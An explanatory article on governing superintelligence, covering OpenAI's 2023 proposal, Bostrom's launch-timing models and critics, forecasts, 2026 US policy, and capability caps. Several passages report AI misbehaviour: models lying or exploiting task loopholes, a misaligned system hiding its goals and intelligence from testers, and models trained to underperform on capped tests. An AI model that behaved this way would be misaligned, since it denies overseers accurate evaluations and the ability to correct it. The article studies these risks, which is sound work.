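# Governing superintelligence: institutions, timing and who decides

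## What governing superintelligence means and how the question was first put

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, planning and persuasion. Several AI companies say they aim to build it. Governing superintelligence means deciding whether and when anyone may build it, what rules the builders must follow, and who can enforce those rules. Proposals include international inspectors, limits on computing power and outright bans, which go further than ordinary AI regulation of products that people already use.

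The statistician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The practical question of which bodies should hold which powers reached a wide audience in May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a short post about it.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most writers expect it to arrive before superintelligence, and some treat it as the more urgent threshold because AGI could do the research that leads to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take this view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all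 cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development.

Developers create an AI model by training it, which means running data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, while an automated process changes the weights to improve the output. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. Training and inference both use compute, which is computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips.

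The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its computers perform. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so that run would take one chip more than a century, or 2,000 chips at full speed a little over three weeks. Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their day, therefore need thousands of expensive chips, and many proposals for governing superintelligence start with counting those chips.

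Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because nobody writes the system's behaviour by hand. Engineers cannot directly set the goals of a model with hundreds of billions of weights the way they can debug a line of code.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI. If they did it well, each generation could speed up the next. Scher and colleagues think this loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The independent forecasters they cite gave median dates from 2028 to 2033 for when AI can take over AI research. Nobody has observed the full loop, and how fast it would run is one of the main disagreements in this debate.

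### OpenAI's post of May 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief executive, president and chief scientist. They called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. The Decoder's news report on the post, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, presented this possibility as a flat prediction. As the report also noted, the three left the word "superintelligence" rather open, describing it only as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

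Their first proposal was that the leading development efforts coordinate to keep development safe and give society time to absorb the results. Either major governments could set up a joint project that includes many of the existing efforts, or the developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. They did not propose a way to measure capability that would show whether a developer had exceeded the cap.

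"Governance of superintelligence" proposed a new organisation resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Altman had already called for such a body at a US Senate hearing. It would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a system is deployed, and set how securely the developer must guard it. Tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, the proposal suggested. Companies would first adopt parts of the future agency's rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then put them into force. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, and leave questions such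 as what an AI may say to each country.

Their remaining proposal was technical research into making a superintelligence safe, which they called an open question. Their proposed agency would therefore have had to test systems against safety standards that nobody yet knew how to write.

Altman and his co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They wrote that the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies, and that applying the strict rules to them would weaken the focus on the dangerous ones. The threshold exempted the products OpenAI was selling in 2023, so they had a commercial stake in where it was set, though their argument may still be right.

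The post says that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults for AI systems. It acknowledges that it was not yet clear how to design a mechanism for this, and promises experiments.

They closed by asking why anyone should build the technology at all. They expected it to make the world much better and thought stopping it would be risky and difficult. The cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders grows, and the rewards are enormous, so stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

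This last claim is hard to reconcile with the proposed agency. An inspectorate with authority over any effort above a threshold must also find undeclared efforts, largely by tracking chips and electricity, as an authority enforcing a ban would. Scher and colleagues argue that such tracking is practical because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Even so, their plan forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and it relies on intelligence agencies, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Whether that amounts to a global surveillance regime depends partly on how the term is defined. A ban probably needs more surveillance than a licensing scheme, since progress in algorithms keeps lowering the number of chips that a dangerous project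 would use. Scher and colleagues restrict some research for that reason.

### Why superintelligence might need rules of its own

Regulators develop most safety rules by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rules. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought this approach too slow for superintelligence, which they said might threaten human existence and compared with nuclear energy and synthetic biology. Scher and colleagues make the argument more precisely. They write that humanity could probably survive the dangers of AI as a tool in human hands, which they list as mass unemployment, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and oppressive surveillance. They worry more about an AI system capable enough to disempower people permanently, either on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side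 effect of pursuing some other goal. People could not write better rules after such an accident because they would no longer have the power to do so.

A regulator can usually rely on the state being stronger than the firm. The 2023 post compared superintelligence to a large corporation, which governments do manage to regulate. Later writers consider more powerful AI. AI that undermines nuclear deterrence could tempt a rival to strike first, and AI that takes over policing and propaganda could let a small group hold power with little cooperation from anyone else. If a single project reached that point, its owner, or the system itself, might be more powerful than the governments meant to supervise it. It is uncertain how quickly ability inside a data centre would turn into that kind of power, since factories and armies take time to build. But a rule that depends on the state being stronger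 has to be put in place while it still is.

The regulator may also not understand what it regulates. An aviation inspector can work out why an engine failed, but an inspector with all of a model's weights still cannot say with certainty why the model made a particular choice, or how it would act in conditions unlike its training. A licensing office would therefore be certifying something it has no means of testing. Scher and colleagues conclude that licensing is not enough, because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align advanced AI.

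Their evidence is that developers have not solved easier problems of the same kind. Users can still get models to produce output that developers tried to block, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks instead of doing them. These failures are convincing evidence that current training methods are not robust, but weaker evidence that developers will fail to solve the harder problem before superintelligence arrives. The four authors say they do not fully defend that second claim. OpenAI's leaders considered the same unsolved problem in 2023 and concluded that it needed more research while development continued.

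### The doubters, and where capabilities stand

Some critics reject the whole category. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for an influential critique of large language models, replied that focusing on hypothetical future minds distracts from harms companies are causing now. They listed worker exploitation, massive data taking, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general technologies did. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

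Supporters of special rules usually reply by citing probabilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But the survey responses were conditional on AI coming to outperform humans at all tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon, so the survey cannot settle the dispute with them.

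The charge of distraction is easier to answer in principle. OpenAI's exemption for weaker systems leaves ordinary law free to deal with present harms, and a government can do that while also governing superintelligence. But the critics have reason to doubt that governments with limited time and staff would do both.

Recent evidence makes it hard to call automated AI research a fantasy, but it does not show that superintelligence is near. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The figure for GPT-4, the leading model when OpenAI's post appeared, was about three and a half minutes. METR adds that its current set of tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of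 the code it merged in May 2026, and that by August Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. What they imply is in dispute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon. Jowi Morales, in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), judged the newest models extremely good at particular tasks but nowhere near superintelligence, though he offered no measurement.

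### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also meant artificial intelligence in general in American government documents. President Donald Trump announced on 22 September that he wanted to rename AI, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law permits. Trump explained to reporters that "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

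The order defines SI exactly as federal law already defines AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which includes a spam filter. The Department of Energy's general page on AI, which dates from November 2024, is now titled *Super Intelligence* (2024), but the image file at the top is still named "Artificial Intelligence Banner". In December Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

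The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties. Trump asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by late November, but only Congress can adopt one. On the day he signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the accord covers frontier models of the kind that companies already train and sell, and its commitments on internal controls and outside audits are voluntary.

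Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the same month. The bill, which neither chamber has passed, uses "superintelligence" in its older sense. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the second criterion, the ban could cover a system that is worse than people at many things.

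Chinese texts use the term "AI". After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. An agreement with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore concern AI of any kind, and whether it covers systems more capable than people will depend on its terms.

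### The questions that follow

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever left most of the hard decisions open, and people who take superintelligence seriously still disagree about nearly all of them. When should anyone build it, if ever, and how early must preparation begin? Should rules limit the size of training runs, the abilities of finished systems or research itself, and from what point? How would the parties to an agreement detect cheating? What would keep rival companies and states in the agreement if leaving early might bring a decisive lead? What kind of institution could run the agreement, and would the United States and China accept one they did not control? Who among companies, governments and the public should have the authority to decide, both before such a system exists and once it can outthink the people in charge of it?

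## When to build superintelligence and when to prepare for it

The best time to build superintelligence, if there is one, depends on how dangerous the system would be, how quickly research could make it safer, and what people lose while they wait. The deadline for governments to have laws, inspectors and agreements in place depends instead on when someone becomes able to build it, which could be long before anyone should. People who want superintelligence soon and people who want to ban it may therefore need some of the same institutions by the same date.

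### The cost of never building it

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins with the roughly 170,000 people who die every day without superintelligence, whereas most arguments about the launch date begin with the danger. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading because people who decline to launch are not safe either.

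He adopts a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for another paper, which he says he may never write.

In his simplest model the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he estimates, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. A person whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better for life expectancy when

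(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The general condition also allows for how good those years are:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m more years on average, so the 40 and 1,400 remaining years in the main example give m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. A person's remaining life is worth q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a successful one. The condition follows from comparing q₀/m₀ with (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. If a year of life after the launch were twice as good as one before it, the cut-offs would rise from 97.1 to 98.6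 per cent and from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Some people care less about later years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present ones and 40 are worth about 18, so Bostrom's formulas lower the cut-off to about 44 per cent. That would still be an extraordinary risk to accept, but many people who worry about AI think the danger is lower, so for them it is more useful to ask whether waiting would help.

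### How long to wait

Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting then makes the launch safer, but about one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. Write P for the current risk and r for the rate at which it shrinks, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. In Bostrom's model it pays to keep waiting as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

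The left side is the risk that more research would remove. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked, with a small deduction for the time a person enjoys before launch. Rearranging gives (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r) as the level of risk at which to launch. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change this level. The best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, or to a little over 3 per cent if it halves every year.

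The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the result at a 3 per cent discount rate in brackets.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | now (now) | now (now) | now (never) | now (never) |
| 1% | now (now) | now (now) | now (29.1 years) | 14.3 years (75.8 years) |
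| 10% | now (now) | 8.1 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
| 90% | 8.2 months (8.2 months) | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

Long delays make sense when the starting risk is high and research lowers it slowly. If research achieves nothing, waiting only costs lives, and if research is very fast there is soon little left to wait for. (For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the published table repeats the figure of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

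The best delay is shorter if life would be better after the launch. At the 3 per cent discount rate, with a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, doubling the quality of life after the launch cuts the best delay from 11.3 years to 6.7. Making that life a thousand times better would change little more, because the main concern is then living long enough to reach it. A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that it favours an earlier launch instead of a later one, since impatient people want the good years sooner.

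Risk aversion lengthens the optimal delay. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value each additional year somewhat less than the one before. When Bostrom accounts for this, using a value from health economics, the delay in the same example rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even then, launching at the best moment carries about a 21 per cent chance of human extinction.

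These results do not always favour haste. Under this model, someone who puts the present risk at 50 per cent and expects steady but moderate progress in reducing it should wait about a decade. But nobody has measured how quickly research lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so the rate of progress in the model is an assumption, and changing it can shift the best delay by decades.

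### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Progress on safety may also be uneven. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after AGI becomes available, when they can test the actual system and use it to help. In one of his scenarios, the risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. The first 1.3 years would remove almost half the risk. With the discounting and risk aversion described above, the best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent.

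The same reasoning can favour reaching AGI sooner and then pausing before launch, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, and the risk is now 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then. If a decision-maker could bring AGI forward at will, the model's best plan would be to reach it at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

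The advice depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system safely, and on the system showing them what it is really like. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its goals and its intelligence, and says that experiments are starting to find in current models the situational awareness this requires. If he is right, some of the rapid progress that Bostrom expects could be illusory, and it would come when the system's owner had most to gain from believing in it.

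Bostrom adds weak safety tests to a later version of the model. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times out of ten, so the tests mostly catch obviously terrible systems. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another they shorten the wait by about two years and slightly raise the risk. The tests are useful because the decision to launch can depend on their results, but Bostrom notes that this requires people willing to let a bad result stop them.

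Events outside AI research would also change the best date to build superintelligence. If people could expect effective anti-ageing treatments within a few years, they could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps 50 years in one of Bostrom's examples. If systems just short of AGI made bioweapons or war more likely, each year of waiting would be more dangerous.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when one is needed. Development may move to less careful countries or, if national security work is exempt, into military programmes with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once it ends. Enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus, and a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

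He finds a pause least troubling when the leading developer chooses it and uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead. His scenarios often call for more than a year, so a voluntary pause would often be too short. A longer one needs an agreement between rivals or a government order, which carries the dangers he describes. He mentions a limited arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

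Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026) in a podcast interview that he prefers a moratorium to a pause, because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks nobody has yet established either the safety or the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence. A long moratorium might become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors stopped betting that it would end. Bostrom fears a lasting halt because, on his figures, people keep dying in the meantime, but Ord thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build superintelligence.

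### Counting people not yet born

Counting future generations changes the calculation far more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considered how many happy lives advanced technology could support across the reachable universe. Every year of delay prevents some of those lives, which is an enormous loss. Yet he concluded that people who want the most total happiness should put the safety of technological development ahead of its speed.

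If a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years, delaying it by one year would lose a billionth of its value. Raising the chance that it exists at all by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of its value, enough to justify a delay of ten million years. Permanent prohibition, however, would lose most of that value if superintelligence is the way to reach such a future.

Delay carries some risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch itself. In this model, the best time to deploy is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same proportion as the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. If d is the yearly background risk and r is the yearly rate at which the launch risk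 falls, the best time to deploy is when the launch risk reaches d/(d + r). In Binder's example, the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, so the best time to launch is when the launch risk is about 1 per cent.

This rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the risk of extinction instead of each person's risk of death. In his model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes, but this does not threaten humanity's survival, because new people are born. At the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk is about 19 per cent for someone who counts only living people and about 1 per cent for someone who wants humanity to survive. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months for the first person and roughly thirty years for the second.

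The longer delay shrinks to about eight years if the background risk is 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent. Anyone who thinks the world without superintelligence is very dangerous therefore has a reason to hurry, even for the sake of future generations.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned how much weight the distant future deserves. According to Harris's *Summary* of his paper "High risk, low reward", he argues that if the risks of extinction are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so. Humanity would probably not last long in a world that stays dangerous, so surviving one threat would protect a shorter future than the astronomical figures are based on. The argument is weaker if superintelligence would end the dangerous period by making civilisation much more secure, as Bostrom hopes it could.

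### What else people care about

People alive today want more than years of healthy life. They want their children to grow up, and many want humanity to continue after them. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom mostly replaces such preferences with a measure of well-being. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

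Häggström is angrier about consent, which he says Bostrom never mentions. A surgeon asks for the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they create superintelligence. The surgery comparison makes this omission hard to defend, because a patient who accepts a risky operation risks only their own life.

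Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states in general terms that surgery is the right comparison for superintelligence, but he can answer critics by saying he was only exploring one moral view. The charge has some basis, since the sentence about surgery is unqualified. But Bostrom says in the introduction whose interests he is counting, and in the conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström is right that some cases call for immediate launch at a 95 per cent risk, but only when safety research makes no progress and nobody discounts the future.

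Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more plausible position and was worth examining separately. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one. He said the wish that the world not end belonged to the analysis he had set aside. He answered the complaint that he had left no place for the patient's preferences by saying that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it.

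Bostrom defended his focus on living people by pointing out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave their successors with large debts. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, since a politician may neglect the climate and still regard extinction as the worst thing that could happen. Giving even modest weight to that outcome would lengthen Bostrom's delays considerably.

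The model also leaves out some possible futures. One reader pointed out that a few people might control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Including that outcome would lower the level of risk worth accepting. Bostrom points out that a misaligned system might not kill everyone, which would raise it. Another reader asked why he treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side case when it might save many of the same lives. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far.

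Even on the narrow view, no single launch date is best for everyone. Bostrom observes that old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay. An average over the world's population doesn't show who would bear the risk for whose benefit.

### When it might arrive

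How long anyone can deliberate depends on how soon someone could build superintelligence. Published forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because they predict different events. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a "country of geniuses in a data center" could come as early as late 2026, or a few years later. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also runs a company whose value depends on it. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for AI taking over AI research.

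Ord's median is later. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that there was a 50 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2038. By this he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the speed of scientific progress. But he could not rule out nine months, an estimate he associated with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

Part of the disagreement is about what drives progress in AI. If it comes mainly from many small improvements to existing methods, present models may already be able to do much of the work, and capabilities could grow explosively. But progress may instead need rare new ideas, and Ord sees no sign yet that the models can produce them. He thinks explosive growth is unlikely but credible.

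He also expects a delay between building a superintelligence and seeing a large effect on the economy. A new superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate who has never held a job, and learning to perform at a senior level could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the work. That delay could give governments time to react, but they could not rely on it, because a system skilled in hacking or weapons research might be dangerous long before it could run a large company.

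A median date is a poor deadline. If Ord's median date of 2038 is right and a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and put into practice, governments that start in 2028 have only an even chance of finishing in time. For much better odds, they would have to start before most of them are convinced the danger is real.

### Preparing early or waiting to learn more

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and their co-authors argue for preparing early. This is partly because automated AI research could speed up progress with little notice, and most of the relevant information stays inside the companies. They are unsure whether a deliberate slowdown would do more good than harm, but they are sure that the kind of slowdown they prefer will be impossible later unless the government prepares for it now.

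Chips are another reason to prepare early. Ord told Wiblin that many are already untracked and that nobody knows how many have been smuggled into China. Each year of unrecorded sales adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which dangerous models eventually run on consumer hardware and no government can control them.

Institutions also take time to build. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it. Ideas for checking compliance can take longer still. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually found they could prove they were giving up bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. He thinks many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day thinking about how to verify one.

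The argument for waiting is that regulators often get rules wrong when they don't understand what they are regulating. They cannot yet say what a superintelligent system would look like, let alone test one. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", in which companies put their effort into paperwork that leaves the risk unchanged. Established firms may also shape the rules to keep out competitors. Fist and colleagues share this concern and rule out any new regulatory apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Warnings that seem false can also discredit the people who gave them. Finally, waiting may make agreement easier. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, more capable systems will make the danger visible to leaders who now find it abstract.

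But waiting does not guarantee better rules. Fist and colleagues point out that a public angered by disruption could push politicians into badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. A government with no experts and no plan would struggle to resist that pressure. Ord's hope also depends on gradual progress, and a sudden advance would leave no time to act on what it revealed.

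Most objections to acting early are to restrictions that bind developers now. They are much weaker against training inspectors, collecting information or working out how to verify an agreement, all of which leave the decision about restrictions open. Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI and slow down at the end requires such work to be done before AGI exists. In his scenario, the safest gains come in the first few months after AGI arrives, and a government that only then began to design a pause would miss them.

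Preparation also carries risks. An agency that can stop a training run may be tempted to misuse that power, and an industry that helps design the tests may design them to suit itself. These risks are reasons to give a new body few powers at first, but it still needs people who understand the technology.

### Preparations for an uncertain date

Fist and colleagues propose criteria for choosing measures. The measures should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. They should have only minor downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others can easily misuse.

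Better reporting passes this test under almost any forecast. A government can require it within a year or two, and the record becomes more useful the longer it runs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Department of Commerce regular confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Fist and colleagues want the law to cover this kind of risk management but let companies decide what they publish about the science of their models. That limits the burden on companies, but it leaves outsiders dependent on them for some of the best evidence about how soon superintelligence might arrive.

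Hiring technical experts into government is useful whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2047, and so is protecting against cyberattacks and other disruptions that weaker AI can already cause. Both would be worth doing even if superintelligence never came.

Verification research depends more on when superintelligence arrives. Chips that can report their own location would take years to design, manufacture and spread, so they could come too late if Amodei is right. Physical inspections and matched cuts in computing power, which Ord also suggests, are cruder but could start sooner. Funding both is sensible because nobody knows which there will be time to use. Early talks with China have similar value, even if they produce no treaty at first, because officials would know whom to call and what the other side could accept.

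It is less clear that Fist and colleagues are right to recommend extending the American lead over China. They argue that a larger lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. It would also allow the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, in which the leader slows down on its own. But the leader might use the time to go faster, and China, if held back, would have less reason to trust the diplomacy that Fist and colleagues also recommend. Over a decade or more, China could also build a supply chain that the United States does not control.

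Immediate restrictions are the hardest to judge. A halt to frontier training would be valuable if superintelligence were a year away, and might be the only measure fast enough to matter. If superintelligence is fifteen years away, a halt now would delay useful applications and could use up public support long before the dangerous period. Ord's moratorium would do less harm today because it forbids something nobody can yet build. But he told Wiblin that it could lead developers to stop just below the limit and keep stockpiling chips, ready to race if it were lifted.

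Given this uncertainty, Ord suggests that different people prepare for different dates. A European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but it could be among the most important projects if it were ten years away. He told Wiblin that governments should guard against an early arrival, when the world would be least prepared, while also starting on treaties and institutions that may take many years. He also warned against giving up principles to please the politicians or companies now in charge, since several administrations could pass before the decisive moment.

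## What rules would limit, and from what point

Any limit on AI development needs a trigger that people can recognise before a dangerous system exists. Some proposals would only slow each year's progress, while others would ban large training runs and certain kinds of research. The stricter proposals mostly come from people who doubt that safety work can catch up while development continues.

### A cap on yearly progress

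In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested capping how much frontier capability grows each year. Developers could keep training and selling models of every kind, as long as the best ones did not improve too fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Capabilities Index, which gives an idea of what a cap would involve. The highest score has recently risen by about 14 to 15 points a year, so halving the rate would mean a limit of roughly 7 points a year.

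GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. Under a cap of 7 points a year, that 17-point gain would take about two years and five months, so a model as good as GPT-6 Astra would arrive around January 2028.

The time a cap adds depends on how far away superintelligence is. A cap that halved today's rate of progress would add ten years if superintelligence were ten years off at that rate, but only one year if it were one year off. The cap would have a larger effect if automated AI research made progress much faster. If the index would otherwise climb by 60 points a year, a limit of 7 points a year would remove almost nine-tenths of the growth.

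The cap is hard to measure because developers keep running out of difficult tests. METR says its tasks cannot reliably measure the longest jobs that the best models complete. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, even a large gain in ability barely changes their scores. On the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use to relate ability to test results, an improvement that raises a score of 50 per cent to 67 would raise a score of 98 per cent only to 99, a difference of half a question on a 50-question test. An inspector could not tell from such a test whether a developer had used a small part of its yearly allowance or all of it.

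Harder tests would help, but someone has to write them faster than models master them and work out how new scores compare with old ones. Developers would also have a reason to keep their best model in-house, or to train it to do badly on the tests that count.

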